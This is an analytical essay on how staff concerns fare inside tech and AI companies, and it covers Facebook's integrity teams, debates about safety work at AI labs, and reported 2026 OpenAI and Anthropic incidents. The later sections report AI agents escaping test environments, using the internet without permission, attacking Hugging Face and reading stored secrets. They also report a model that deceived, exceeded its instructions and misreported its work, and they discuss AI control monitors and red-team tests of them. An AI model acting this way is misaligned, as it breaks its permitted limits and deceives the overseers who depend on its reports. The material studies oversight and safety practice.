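Ordinary engineers have ethical concerns too. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses collected in 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The researchers recruited people through social media, programming sites and a meetup, so the results can't show how common any concern is. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time.

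The engineers' concerns ranged from a single mistake to the whole purpose of their employer, and the larger ones were harder to resolve.

| Concern about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a simulation of construction cranes | The company investigated and found the cause |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, and the engineer quit |
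| A product | Telecom equipment that an engineer suspected was for surveillance | He felt powerless and did less work |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it was pointless to object |

The first two examples come from the same engineer. His colleagues took the crane problem seriously, partly because of several widely reported crane accidents. When he raised the insurance problem, his manager threatened to fire him. He was presumably no less persuasive the second time, but the client didn't want what he was asking for.

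Refusing sometimes worked. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Resignations had mixed results. One client canceled a project after a contractor left, while another company hired a replacement.

Engineers with savings or parents who would help them could take such risks more easily than those with children to support or a visa that depended on their job. A friendly workplace didn't always help, because some people found it harder to confront a boss they liked.

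A larger survey suggests that many developers have such regrets. In January 2026, researchers in Oslo published a 2024 survey of 421 software developers. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. Safety staff at a frontier AI developer might answer quite differently, because they chose their jobs out of such concerns.

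### Soft resistance

Some designers tried to change their companies without openly opposing them. For *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) interviewed 12 people who worked on user experience (studying what users need and designing what they see) and attended 12 professional meetups. In many of his examples, people used an accepted business practice for a purpose their managers hadn't intended.

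A researcher at an educational software company wanted to include students from Native American tribal colleges in her studies. A marketing colleague told her there were too few of these students to justify the cost, so she considered describing them as part of a larger group, rural students. She also kept an "ethical debt" list in her company's bug tracker of problems her team had found but not fixed, and she repeatedly brought them up.

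Wong calls this resistance "soft" because it relies on the ways of thinking it tries to change. In a 2021 paper, *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work*, he argues that such tactics could still lead to real changes. But they have the same weakness as a sustainability manager's business case. The rural category might get the researcher her interviews, but her company could then fill that category without speaking to a tribal college student.

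The debt list seems the easiest of these tactics for AI safety staff to copy. A team could record every test it skipped and every warning it left unresolved before a release, along with who accepted the risk. The list would make these problems harder to forget by the next release, though it wouldn't stop a launch.

In later work, Wong is less hopeful about giving individuals better tools. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) argues that tools don't address differences in power or how business priorities shape technical discussions.

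### Facebook's integrity teams

There is unusually good evidence of what Facebook's integrity teams won and lost because Frances Haugen, a former product manager on one of the teams, copied thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on the documents in September 2021.

In 2018 Facebook changed the formula that decides what users see to favor posts that people would react to, comment on and share. Its researchers found that this also favored angry and misleading posts. Part of the formula boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of users. Staff proposed removing this boost, and Facebook removed it for posts about civic matters and health.

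In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, gave the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a proposal to remove it more widely. Zuckerberg had announced the 2018 change himself, and by Stepanov's account he was open to testing her idea but wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions that change was meant to increase.

The narrower change was a success, especially during a pandemic. But the staff had already shown that the idea was practical, so better evidence of harm might not have been enough to get the rest of their proposal approved. They needed Zuckerberg to accept a lower score on a metric he cared about.

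In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team and moved its members to other parts of the company. Facebook said this would spread the work more widely, while Haugen saw it as a retreat. The shrinking sustainability departments in Germany and Switzerland were just as hard to interpret.

Haugen chose which papers to copy, and Facebook said the reporting on them was misleading. The papers are still better evidence than most interviews, because employees wrote them for each other at the time, not for a researcher years later.

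### Whether safety staff have more leverage

Ethics staff could easily lose their jobs. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost hers in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. More than a thousand colleagues signed a protest letter, but Google did not bring her back. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

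Safety staff at frontier developers are in a stronger position than ethics staff, partly because rival companies want their skills and some of their chief executives already fear a catastrophe. Ethics staff often had to persuade executives that there was a problem at all. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation because it would give executives a reason to listen and give staff a clear standard to cite. Safety staff now have some laws of this kind.

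Anthropic's employees also have much less reason to worry about rent than the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues. But an engineer on a work visa may still have to leave the country if she loses her job, even if she has $10 million in shares.

Employees have more leverage when they act together. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) examines 150 documented collective actions by technology workers, including several successful campaigns. The July 2026 letter from employees of frontier developers shows that many of them would support a common demand, but not how many would refuse to work if their employers ignored it.

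Safety staff may also need more leverage than ethics staff did, because some of them are asking for more. Asking a developer to fix a dangerous behavior before release is like asking for the crane bug to be fixed, and the developer has good reasons to agree. Asking it not to train the next model is closer to asking a payday lender to stop lending. Scarce skills and sympathetic executives should help a great deal with the first request, but it is much less clear that they would be enough for the second.

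## The argument among AI safety researchers about working inside

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether people who fear the technology should work at the companies building it. Much of the argument is in essays and comments on LessWrong and a few related forums. Nearly everyone involved takes the risk of human extinction seriously, so they disagree more about what a worried employee can do than about whether there is a danger.

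### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined a company that is in a great hurry and talks about AI risk without taking it seriously, but employs ten people who worry that its models will turn against it. He thought this could easily happen, either because the leading company is careless or because several companies have powerful models and at least one of them is careless.

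In Shlegeris's description, a careful developer would want less than a 1 percent chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use. The ten people can't get near that. They have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources and ask almost nothing of other teams, who will get rid of anything that slows them down. A complicated system is fine if the ten can run it themselves. Shlegeris's plan tries to do without the help from every rank that reform needed at Kellogg's more successful hospital.

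He thought that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, especially if outsiders designed suitable measures for them in advance. Depending on their skills, he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff. This advice doesn't apply to Anthropic, where so many people would try to implement safeguards that one more would add much less. If he is right, researchers who want to improve a company's safeguards should consider the companies they trust least.

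Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3 percent of the company's computing power, and readers disputed this figure. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the essay's ideas, explained that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers might expect 1 percent. He had argued for more because some of their requests, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own models, would seem reasonable to anyone. Rohin Shah also started from 1 percent but lowered his estimate to about 0.3 percent, arguing that safety work needs less computing power than other research and would seem less useful to a company like this.

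If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing, 3 percent would be $300 million, or $30 million for each of the ten people. A careless company seems unlikely to give that much to people whose concerns it doesn't share. Another commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by 2023, to be used over four years, or 5 percent a year if spread evenly. If a company now uses five times OpenAI's 2023 total each year, 3 percent of its computing is three times what OpenAI promised a year.

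Shah didn't think the figure mattered much, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3 percent. He mainly objected that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work unchanged. Even a team that only wants to read records of what AI agents have done must ask other people where the records are, and information doesn't spread well by default in a fast-moving company of more than 1,000 people. He later allowed that checking agents' work after the fact might be manageable, particularly if the same system also gave the company information it wanted.

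Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AI control at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had control safeguards when the institute began its research, but that OpenAI and Anthropic now run monitors of this kind. This is good evidence that companies will accept some safeguards, but weaker evidence for Shlegeris's scenario, because both companies have far more than ten worried employees. Adoption also doesn't show how much the monitors reduce the risk.

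Other readers thought the company might stop the ten from taking even measures that need few resources. It could keep teams from sharing information, move its most important project to a small trusted group, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. A defender of the idea conceded that some of the ten would need hustle and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers.

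### Whether moderates think more clearly

Later in 2025 Shlegeris made a different argument in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. By "moderates" he meant people like himself, who look for measures that AI companies could adopt with relatively little burden. By "radicals" he meant campaigners, such as the protest group Pause AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want burdensome restrictions.

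He thought moderates have more reason to be well informed, because they spend their time trying to persuade company staff who know the subject and will notice a bluff. A moderate also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. A campaigner mostly addresses politicians and the public, who can't correct her mistakes, and she has to get their attention first.

This is only partly an argument for working inside. Shlegeris works outside the companies, and he wrote that working at one poses substantial risks to a person's judgment. He also said that moderates could think more clearly in these ways and still be wrong about strategy.

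Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that moderates had already been badly wrong. He pointed to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where a well-known report gave 2050 as its median date for AI that could transform the world. In his view, moderates are selected for beliefs that sound reasonable to one another. Shlegeris corrected the date Yudkowsky had given for that report, and another reader corrected his account of a second report. Yudkowsky accepted both corrections. The forecast was also less certain than he implied, since it gave roughly a 25 percent chance of such AI by 2040. Another reader noted that people can hold alarming beliefs and still use moderate methods, as Shlegeris does.

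Several readers disliked the labels. One argued that few people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed that it was about to kill them, so the word suggests that campaigners have overestimated the risk. Others proposed "marginalists" for people who seek small changes, which describes what they do. The objection to "radical" applies less to "tempered radical", because Meyerson and Scully defined the term relative to an organization's dominant culture, not by whether the radical is correct.

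Another objection was that Shlegeris resembled someone looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Physicists get even better feedback than he does, but that doesn't make theirs the right problem to work on. Finding out which cheap safeguard a company will accept is easier than finding out how to change the way the world governs AI, but it may also be less important.

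Another drawback of the feedback moderates get is that it comes from people at AI companies. If everyone a researcher talks to assumes that the next model will come out in March, she may become an expert on what the company can do by March and stop asking whether it should release the model at all. Friendship makes this worse, because it is uncomfortable to think that people you like are doing harm. Shlegeris acknowledged that moderates can become too friendly to the companies. He also said he wrote the essay in about 20 minutes and should have taken longer. His argument seems strongest on technical questions, where company staff know most, and weakest on whether their employer should be in the AI race.

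### Whether to speak openly

Some researchers think staff can stay if they are honest in public. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Buteau and Bagiński, 2025) addressed employees who already believe that the race is unacceptably likely to end in disaster and would prefer a ban on human-level AI. It argued that these employees should say publicly that a saner world would agree not to build dangerously powerful systems until it knew how to do so safely. The employees could say this without resigning or calling the race insane.

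Employees with influence should also persuade their company to let staff say such things without retaliation, and tell the public if it refuses. Buteau and Bagiński wanted the wider safety community to praise people who join a company and speak out, and to be deeply skeptical of the motives of those who stay silent.

They argued that silence stops a shared concern from becoming common knowledge. If 100 researchers privately favor a ban and none says so, each may think she is nearly alone, and a minister may conclude that the experts are content. Silence also gives an excuse to people who joined for other reasons, such as money, and it doesn't protect a researcher's views from the company's influence.

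Many officials do seem to know little about AI risk. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) describes the steps by which a policymaker comes to act on it, and estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author had met in international forums had not reached even the first step. The US Congress is further along. 40 current members have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. These figures suggest that officials need more information, but they don't show that statements by company employees would meet that need.

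A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that he disagreed with the proposal and did not intend to follow it. He didn't think a ban was politically feasible. If he called for one, he expected that either nobody would notice or people inside the company would notice and be annoyed. He feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers, which would make it harder to influence important decisions, but he was not much worried about being fired. He preferred writing an internal memo and getting colleagues to read it. He also warned against treating disagreement as a sign of corruption.

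His critics answered that a memo doesn't inform the public, and that companies use alignment research to justify the race. They thought a researcher should consider working elsewhere if her company stopped her from talking to the media because she had said the race was dangerous. His plan also resembles the effectiveness trap, so he has a reason to decide in advance what he would risk his influence for, though the resemblance doesn't make the plan wrong.

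The consequences of speaking up probably vary by company. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote that a worldwide moratorium would be a substantial improvement. He said he regularly expressed such views at work and suffered little for it, but didn't expect this to be true elsewhere. Transformer reports that developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they started to sell products.

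The DeepMind researcher also said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies publicly called for everyone, including their own employer, to stop. Less than a year later, more than 1,300 signed the July 2026 letter. The letter doesn't refute him, because it made a much milder request, for tools to slow automated AI development. But it suggests that many employees will speak out if they can do it together and don't have to call for a ban. Staff who ask for less probably can't count on colleagues who demand a ban to make them look reasonable, since radical goals alone had no reliable effect in the experiments on radical flanks.

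### The case that safety work does harm

Remmelt Ellen rejects even the jobs that Shlegeris wants people to take. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gave four reasons:

- Safety researchers can't catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
- Their work helps the company build products. Methods for inspecting or aligning a model can also make it more useful, and research on a dangerous ability can give colleagues ideas for new ones.
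- Competition changes the job. A manager can tell a safety researcher to work on something she never agreed to do, and she must comply or risk being fired.
- A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

Training models on human ratings is a well-known example that supports the product argument. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. This shows that safety work can have a commercial benefit, but Ellen's conclusion holds only if the harm from that benefit is larger than the reduction in risk, and he estimates neither. His first reason would also count against similar research outside the companies, unless that research has a purpose other than making their models safe.

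80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that lists jobs at AI developers, disagreed with him, replying that working at one can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. Ellen objected that many people would apply from its job board without reading its warnings. Another reader asked whether the organization was making the companies seem more reputable, which is the fourth reason applied to an outside organization.

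Others defended these jobs by arguing that if a worried researcher declines one, the company will hire someone less skilled or less concerned and still advertise its safety team. This argument is weaker for the best researchers, because the company may not find a replacement. Being hard to replace gives them bargaining power, but it also makes them more responsible for whatever their work speeds up. Ellen answered that people shouldn't consider the decision only as individuals. If the whole safety community stopped recommending these jobs, he thought, many more people would realize that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain.

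The defenders also argued that coworkers' beliefs tend to converge, so a company where some employees keep saying that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. One commenter thought that engineers who build the models might be more persuasive than safety staff, because colleagues can't dismiss them as people paid to worry. But in a large company, a few worried employees may change their own views more than they change their colleagues'.

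Insiders may also see a danger that the company hides from outsiders, and be able to warn people about it. Ellen asked why no insider had done so yet. His opponent replied that there was nothing to reveal in early 2024, because everyone knew what the companies were trying to build and the models were not yet dangerous enough. Ellen wanted employees to act much earlier, for example by revealing illegal use of data. Critics of these jobs add that a new employee may never see the most sensitive information, and that someone who expects only one chance to warn people may wait too long.

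### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) considered most of these objections just before he joined Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying AI risk, and wrote the second of the reports that Yudkowsky criticized. Anthropic hired him to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave.

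Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. This is close to the statement that Buteau and Bagiński had asked for two months earlier. It shows that at least one company will employ someone who says such things, though Carlsmith was already well known for his views.

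He joined because he thought working there might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also believed, though less confidently than he would have liked, that Anthropic does more good than harm. It can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admitted that this thought experiment should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. But his decision didn't depend on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, because he thought a person can do good even at an organization that does harm overall.

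The weakest part of his case is in a footnote. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a significant cost to its business. But some of the good he hopes Anthropic will do, such as supporting a pause at the right time, could be very expensive. He thinks Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race to do the right thing, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

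Carlsmith took some precautions. He and Anthropic agreed that it would have to approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He also published his main views before joining so that others could see whether they changed. But he accepted that he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company.

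Carlsmith also planned to live so that he could afford to lose his job and the value of his shares. One reader asked why he would take shares at all, since someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying no. This is a good objection, because being able to afford a loss doesn't remove the incentive to avoid it. The public sale of Anthropic's shares a year later made that incentive easier to see. Another critic thought the essay read like a case against taking the job, and that Carlsmith could do more good by working toward an international treaty.

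Carlsmith's position had changed little when he returned to the subject as an Anthropic employee. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he still supported serious efforts to slow AI and rejected the idea that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for a slowdown. He also worried that international restraint could concentrate power.

That essay examines the argument that a company or country must race because others will. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This gives some support to open statements,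 because employees who say they would welcome a joint halt may make one seem more likely. Such statements don't help with a rival who thinks the risk is imaginary and would rush anyway.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of the dispute is about values, such as whether it is wrong to help build something so dangerous even if you make it safer. But much of it depends on facts that nobody has established:

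1. How much do the safeguards that a careless company would tolerate reduce the risk of catastrophe? Shlegeris thinks they could reduce it substantially, and Ellen thinks they can't keep up with the models.
2. Would companies have adopted these safeguards anyway? Shlegeris believes that his and his colleagues' work on control made a big difference to companies' plans. One of his readers thought the idea so obvious that they would probably have tried it without him.
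3. How much sooner do dangerous models arrive because of safety research, and would someone else have done the same work?
4. What happens to employees' influence after they call for a halt in public? The DeepMind researcher expects them to lose some of it, and his critics expect them to make it easier for others to speak.
5. Do policymakers act differently when the warning comes from inside a company?
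6. How far do people's views move toward their employer's after they join, and do they notice?
7. Will a company that employs many worried people give up a large amount of money when they ask it to? Even Carlsmith is reluctant to count on this.

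## What happened to warnings raised inside AI developers

Leaked messages, news reports and the companies' own statements show what happened several times when safety staff at AI developers wanted something costly. Most of this evidence is about OpenAI, and most is from 2026.

### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Safety staff won a public promise that the team would get 20 percent of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, the resource most in demand at the company.

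The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20 percent.

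Some of the team's members continued similar research on other teams. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on long-term AI safety remained by August 2024. He thought those who left were "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it did not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI's computing power tripled every year and the team got an equal part of the promised amount each year. OpenAI would have kept its promise, but the team's share of the company's computing power would have fallen from 5 percent in 2023 to less than 2 percent in 2024 and about 0.2 percent in 2026. Safety staff would do better to ask for a share of each quarter's computing power, and for someone outside the company to check that they get it.

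### The emails about testing

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) made the exchange public on September 29.

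The reporters saw the messages, so this part of the story is fairly certain. The evidence that OpenAI took no extra precautions afterward is the employees' word. According to 凤凰网's detailed Chinese account of the article, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), staff had been raising concerns about testing for months. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

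Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said the company recognized it had to move faster. His reported reply did not address the two emails.

It is less clear that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. On July 19, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

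Executives rejected the emailed warning, but on-call staff, not executives, let the test continue in June. Better monitoring would have given the staff more alerts, but they might have explained those away too.

Outsiders with proof of a problem also had trouble being heard. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey disparaged their efforts in a shared channel but later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. His report sat in the official queue until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded promptly.

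These cases suggest that executives did not discount the two employees merely because they were safety-minded insiders. OpenAI seems to have been slow to respond to most bad news about security, whoever brought it. The hospital managers Jane Dutton studied believed that it helps to know whom to approach, and Wardle's experience also fits that view.

### Years of warnings about security

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, draws on five people familiar with the matter. Employees began raising concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. One reason was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects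 unrelated to their own work. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict controls, and that the shared code doesn't include its models' weights. Spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the program "doing its job".

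The largest of those actions came in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. On November 2, a day before Reuters published its story, OpenAI announced a security project with outside researchers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). Reuters had asked the company for comment, so the coming story may have influenced the timing.

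Sottiaux moved the engineers nearly four years after the first warnings and within weeks of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The attack was probably the main reason for the move. The earlier complaints may still have helped, because people who have complained about a weakness for years can tell a new team where to start.

This case is discouraging because the employees had a strong business argument. Stolen research would help OpenAI's competitors, so executives had a reason to act even if they didn't care about strangers or believe in a distant catastrophe. OpenAI still seems to have put speed ahead of security for years. A researcher whose concern has no commercial value to the company will probably find it even harder to persuade executives.

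### The training pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from working on research tasks in which they could run code or use the internet, then let the tasks resume one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on the models it planned to release next. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes these steps and the "great cost and delays" of meeting stricter security standards.

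The attack was one reason OpenAI gave. The other was an evaluation of Astra, an unreleased model. On August 7 the company said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required this because models at the critical level must have safeguards during development, even if the company has no plan to release them.

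This is good evidence that a rule written in advance can influence a decision. Staff ran an evaluation and could not show that the model was below a limit in the policy, and the company slowed down. OpenAI also stated that Astra had no part in exploiting Hugging Face, which suggests the evaluation was a separate reason for slowing down. But Sabin reports that another model from the same family got into OpenAI's internal systems in July. Executives might also have found it easier to dispute an uncertain result if the company hadn't been in the news for weeks.

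Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing training because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to a quotation on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Finding misalignment is part of alignment researchers' work, so their results evidently reached him. Even so, the company began training its more powerful model ten days after the August statement.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a test environment reached an outside chatbot service without permission. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on September 25 OpenAI began a second pause, halting training of its latest models, and said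 it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

Governments probably had less influence on these decisions. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, after the company announced its first pause. By September lawmakers were pressing AI developers to slow down, but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

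Regulation may have mattered more in the background. In May, OpenAI had published a document explaining how its safety practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. A company takes a larger legal risk if it ignores a safety policy it has described to regulators. Nobody has shown that this risk affected the decision about Astra, though a lawyer could easily have mentioned it.

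### Wider monitoring at OpenAI

In its August statement, OpenAI conceded part of what the two employees had said. It said it had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack.

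It also changed what happens after an alert. In June the staff on call could let a test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts a worried engineer in a much better position, because she no longer has to prove that something is wrong.

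OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The 2023 pledge happened to use the same percentage, but of a much larger total.

Two outside researchers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, also tested OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks with deep access. They reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October 2026, that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August statement, which said its monitoring had earlier focused on the most advanced of those runs. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also from October, that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

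METR described gaps in the system as it stood on July 21, the same day Axios reported OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. The attack and the outside test came so close together that the public evidence can't separate their effects. The published report came too late to have caused the August changes, but the testers might have told OpenAI their findings before then.

Two OpenAI safety employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, helped outsiders investigate the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies from Korbak, Balesni and a third safety employee, Wang. OpenAI dismissed all three in October. Balesni also spoke with board members and senior executives about commitments to keep models' reasoning open to inspection. The three wanted OpenAI to keep Altman's public promise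 of September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

The signatories are defending their own conduct in the letter, so they may overstate their importance. But they are surely right that an outside evaluator needs help from people who know the company. An evaluator with three weeks can waste much of that time learning which system does what. Employees whom the published report never names may therefore deserve part of the credit for a change that follows an outside assessment.

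According to the letter, Jasmine Wang, the third signatory, coined the term "pacing". In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularized it, and three weeks later the company used the word in the title of its August statement. Companies can easily adopt a critic's word without changing much, as sustainability managers have seen. In this case, OpenAI had at least paused some training as well.

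### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized task and the other on reporting what it had done.

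In this case a test delayed a profitable model, so the safety procedures behind it had a practical effect. 凤凰网 also attributes the decision to researchers' safety concerns. This is the strongest public case of safety staff influencing a release at OpenAI.

However, the circumstances were unusually favorable. OpenAI had paused training three days earlier, and another incident soon after a release would have been very embarrassing. The model's faults would also have bothered customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The delay may have done OpenAI little harm, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195*. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether executives would give up a model that customers loved because of a danger only the safety team could see.

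Jain's comparison with the previous model is also slightly worrying, because NASA's standard for the O-rings drifted through similar comparisons. OpenAI may have had a fixed limit too. If so, it would be more useful to publish how far the model was from that limit.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and disclosed three cases in which models had reached real systems from a test environment. All three happened during tests with an outside partner, and two affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

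The response was substantial, since 150 engineers is almost 3 percent of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic disclosed its incidents in the weeks after OpenAI's, and a competitor's accident probably prompted the review. There is no public evidence on whether Anthropic's safety staff had asked for such a review before.

A smaller case from March 2026 is easier to interpret. David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported that he found several new ones, some of which have since been fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

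Anthropic let Rein in four months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the reason. He found the weaknesses, but people at Anthropic gave him access to the systems and answered his questions. Outside assessors and insiders seem to have improved something together before a public disaster. The improvement was also a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model would have been.

Google has disclosed a similar escape from a test environment, but little is public about what safety staff at Google DeepMind had asked for beforehand. Those staff have helped write the rules. Anca Dragan, who led safety and alignment research there, introduced the company's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 with Helen King and Allan Dafoe. Writing a policy gives staff influence, as the August decision about Astra suggests. Its value depends on whether the company follows the policy when a result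 is inconvenient, and there is no well-documented public example of Google DeepMind doing so.

### Why failures are easier to find

These cases are a biased sample of the warnings that staff have raised. After a disaster, reporters look for people who predicted it, and those people have a reason to talk. If a manager reads an email and fixes the problem before anything goes wrong, reporters have nothing to cover.

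Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often managers ignore warnings. Suppose staff at a hypothetical company raise 100 serious warnings, and managers act on 60 and ignore 40. If the public learns of ten that managers ignored and two that they acted on, it will seem that managers ignore five warnings out of six, rather than two out of five.

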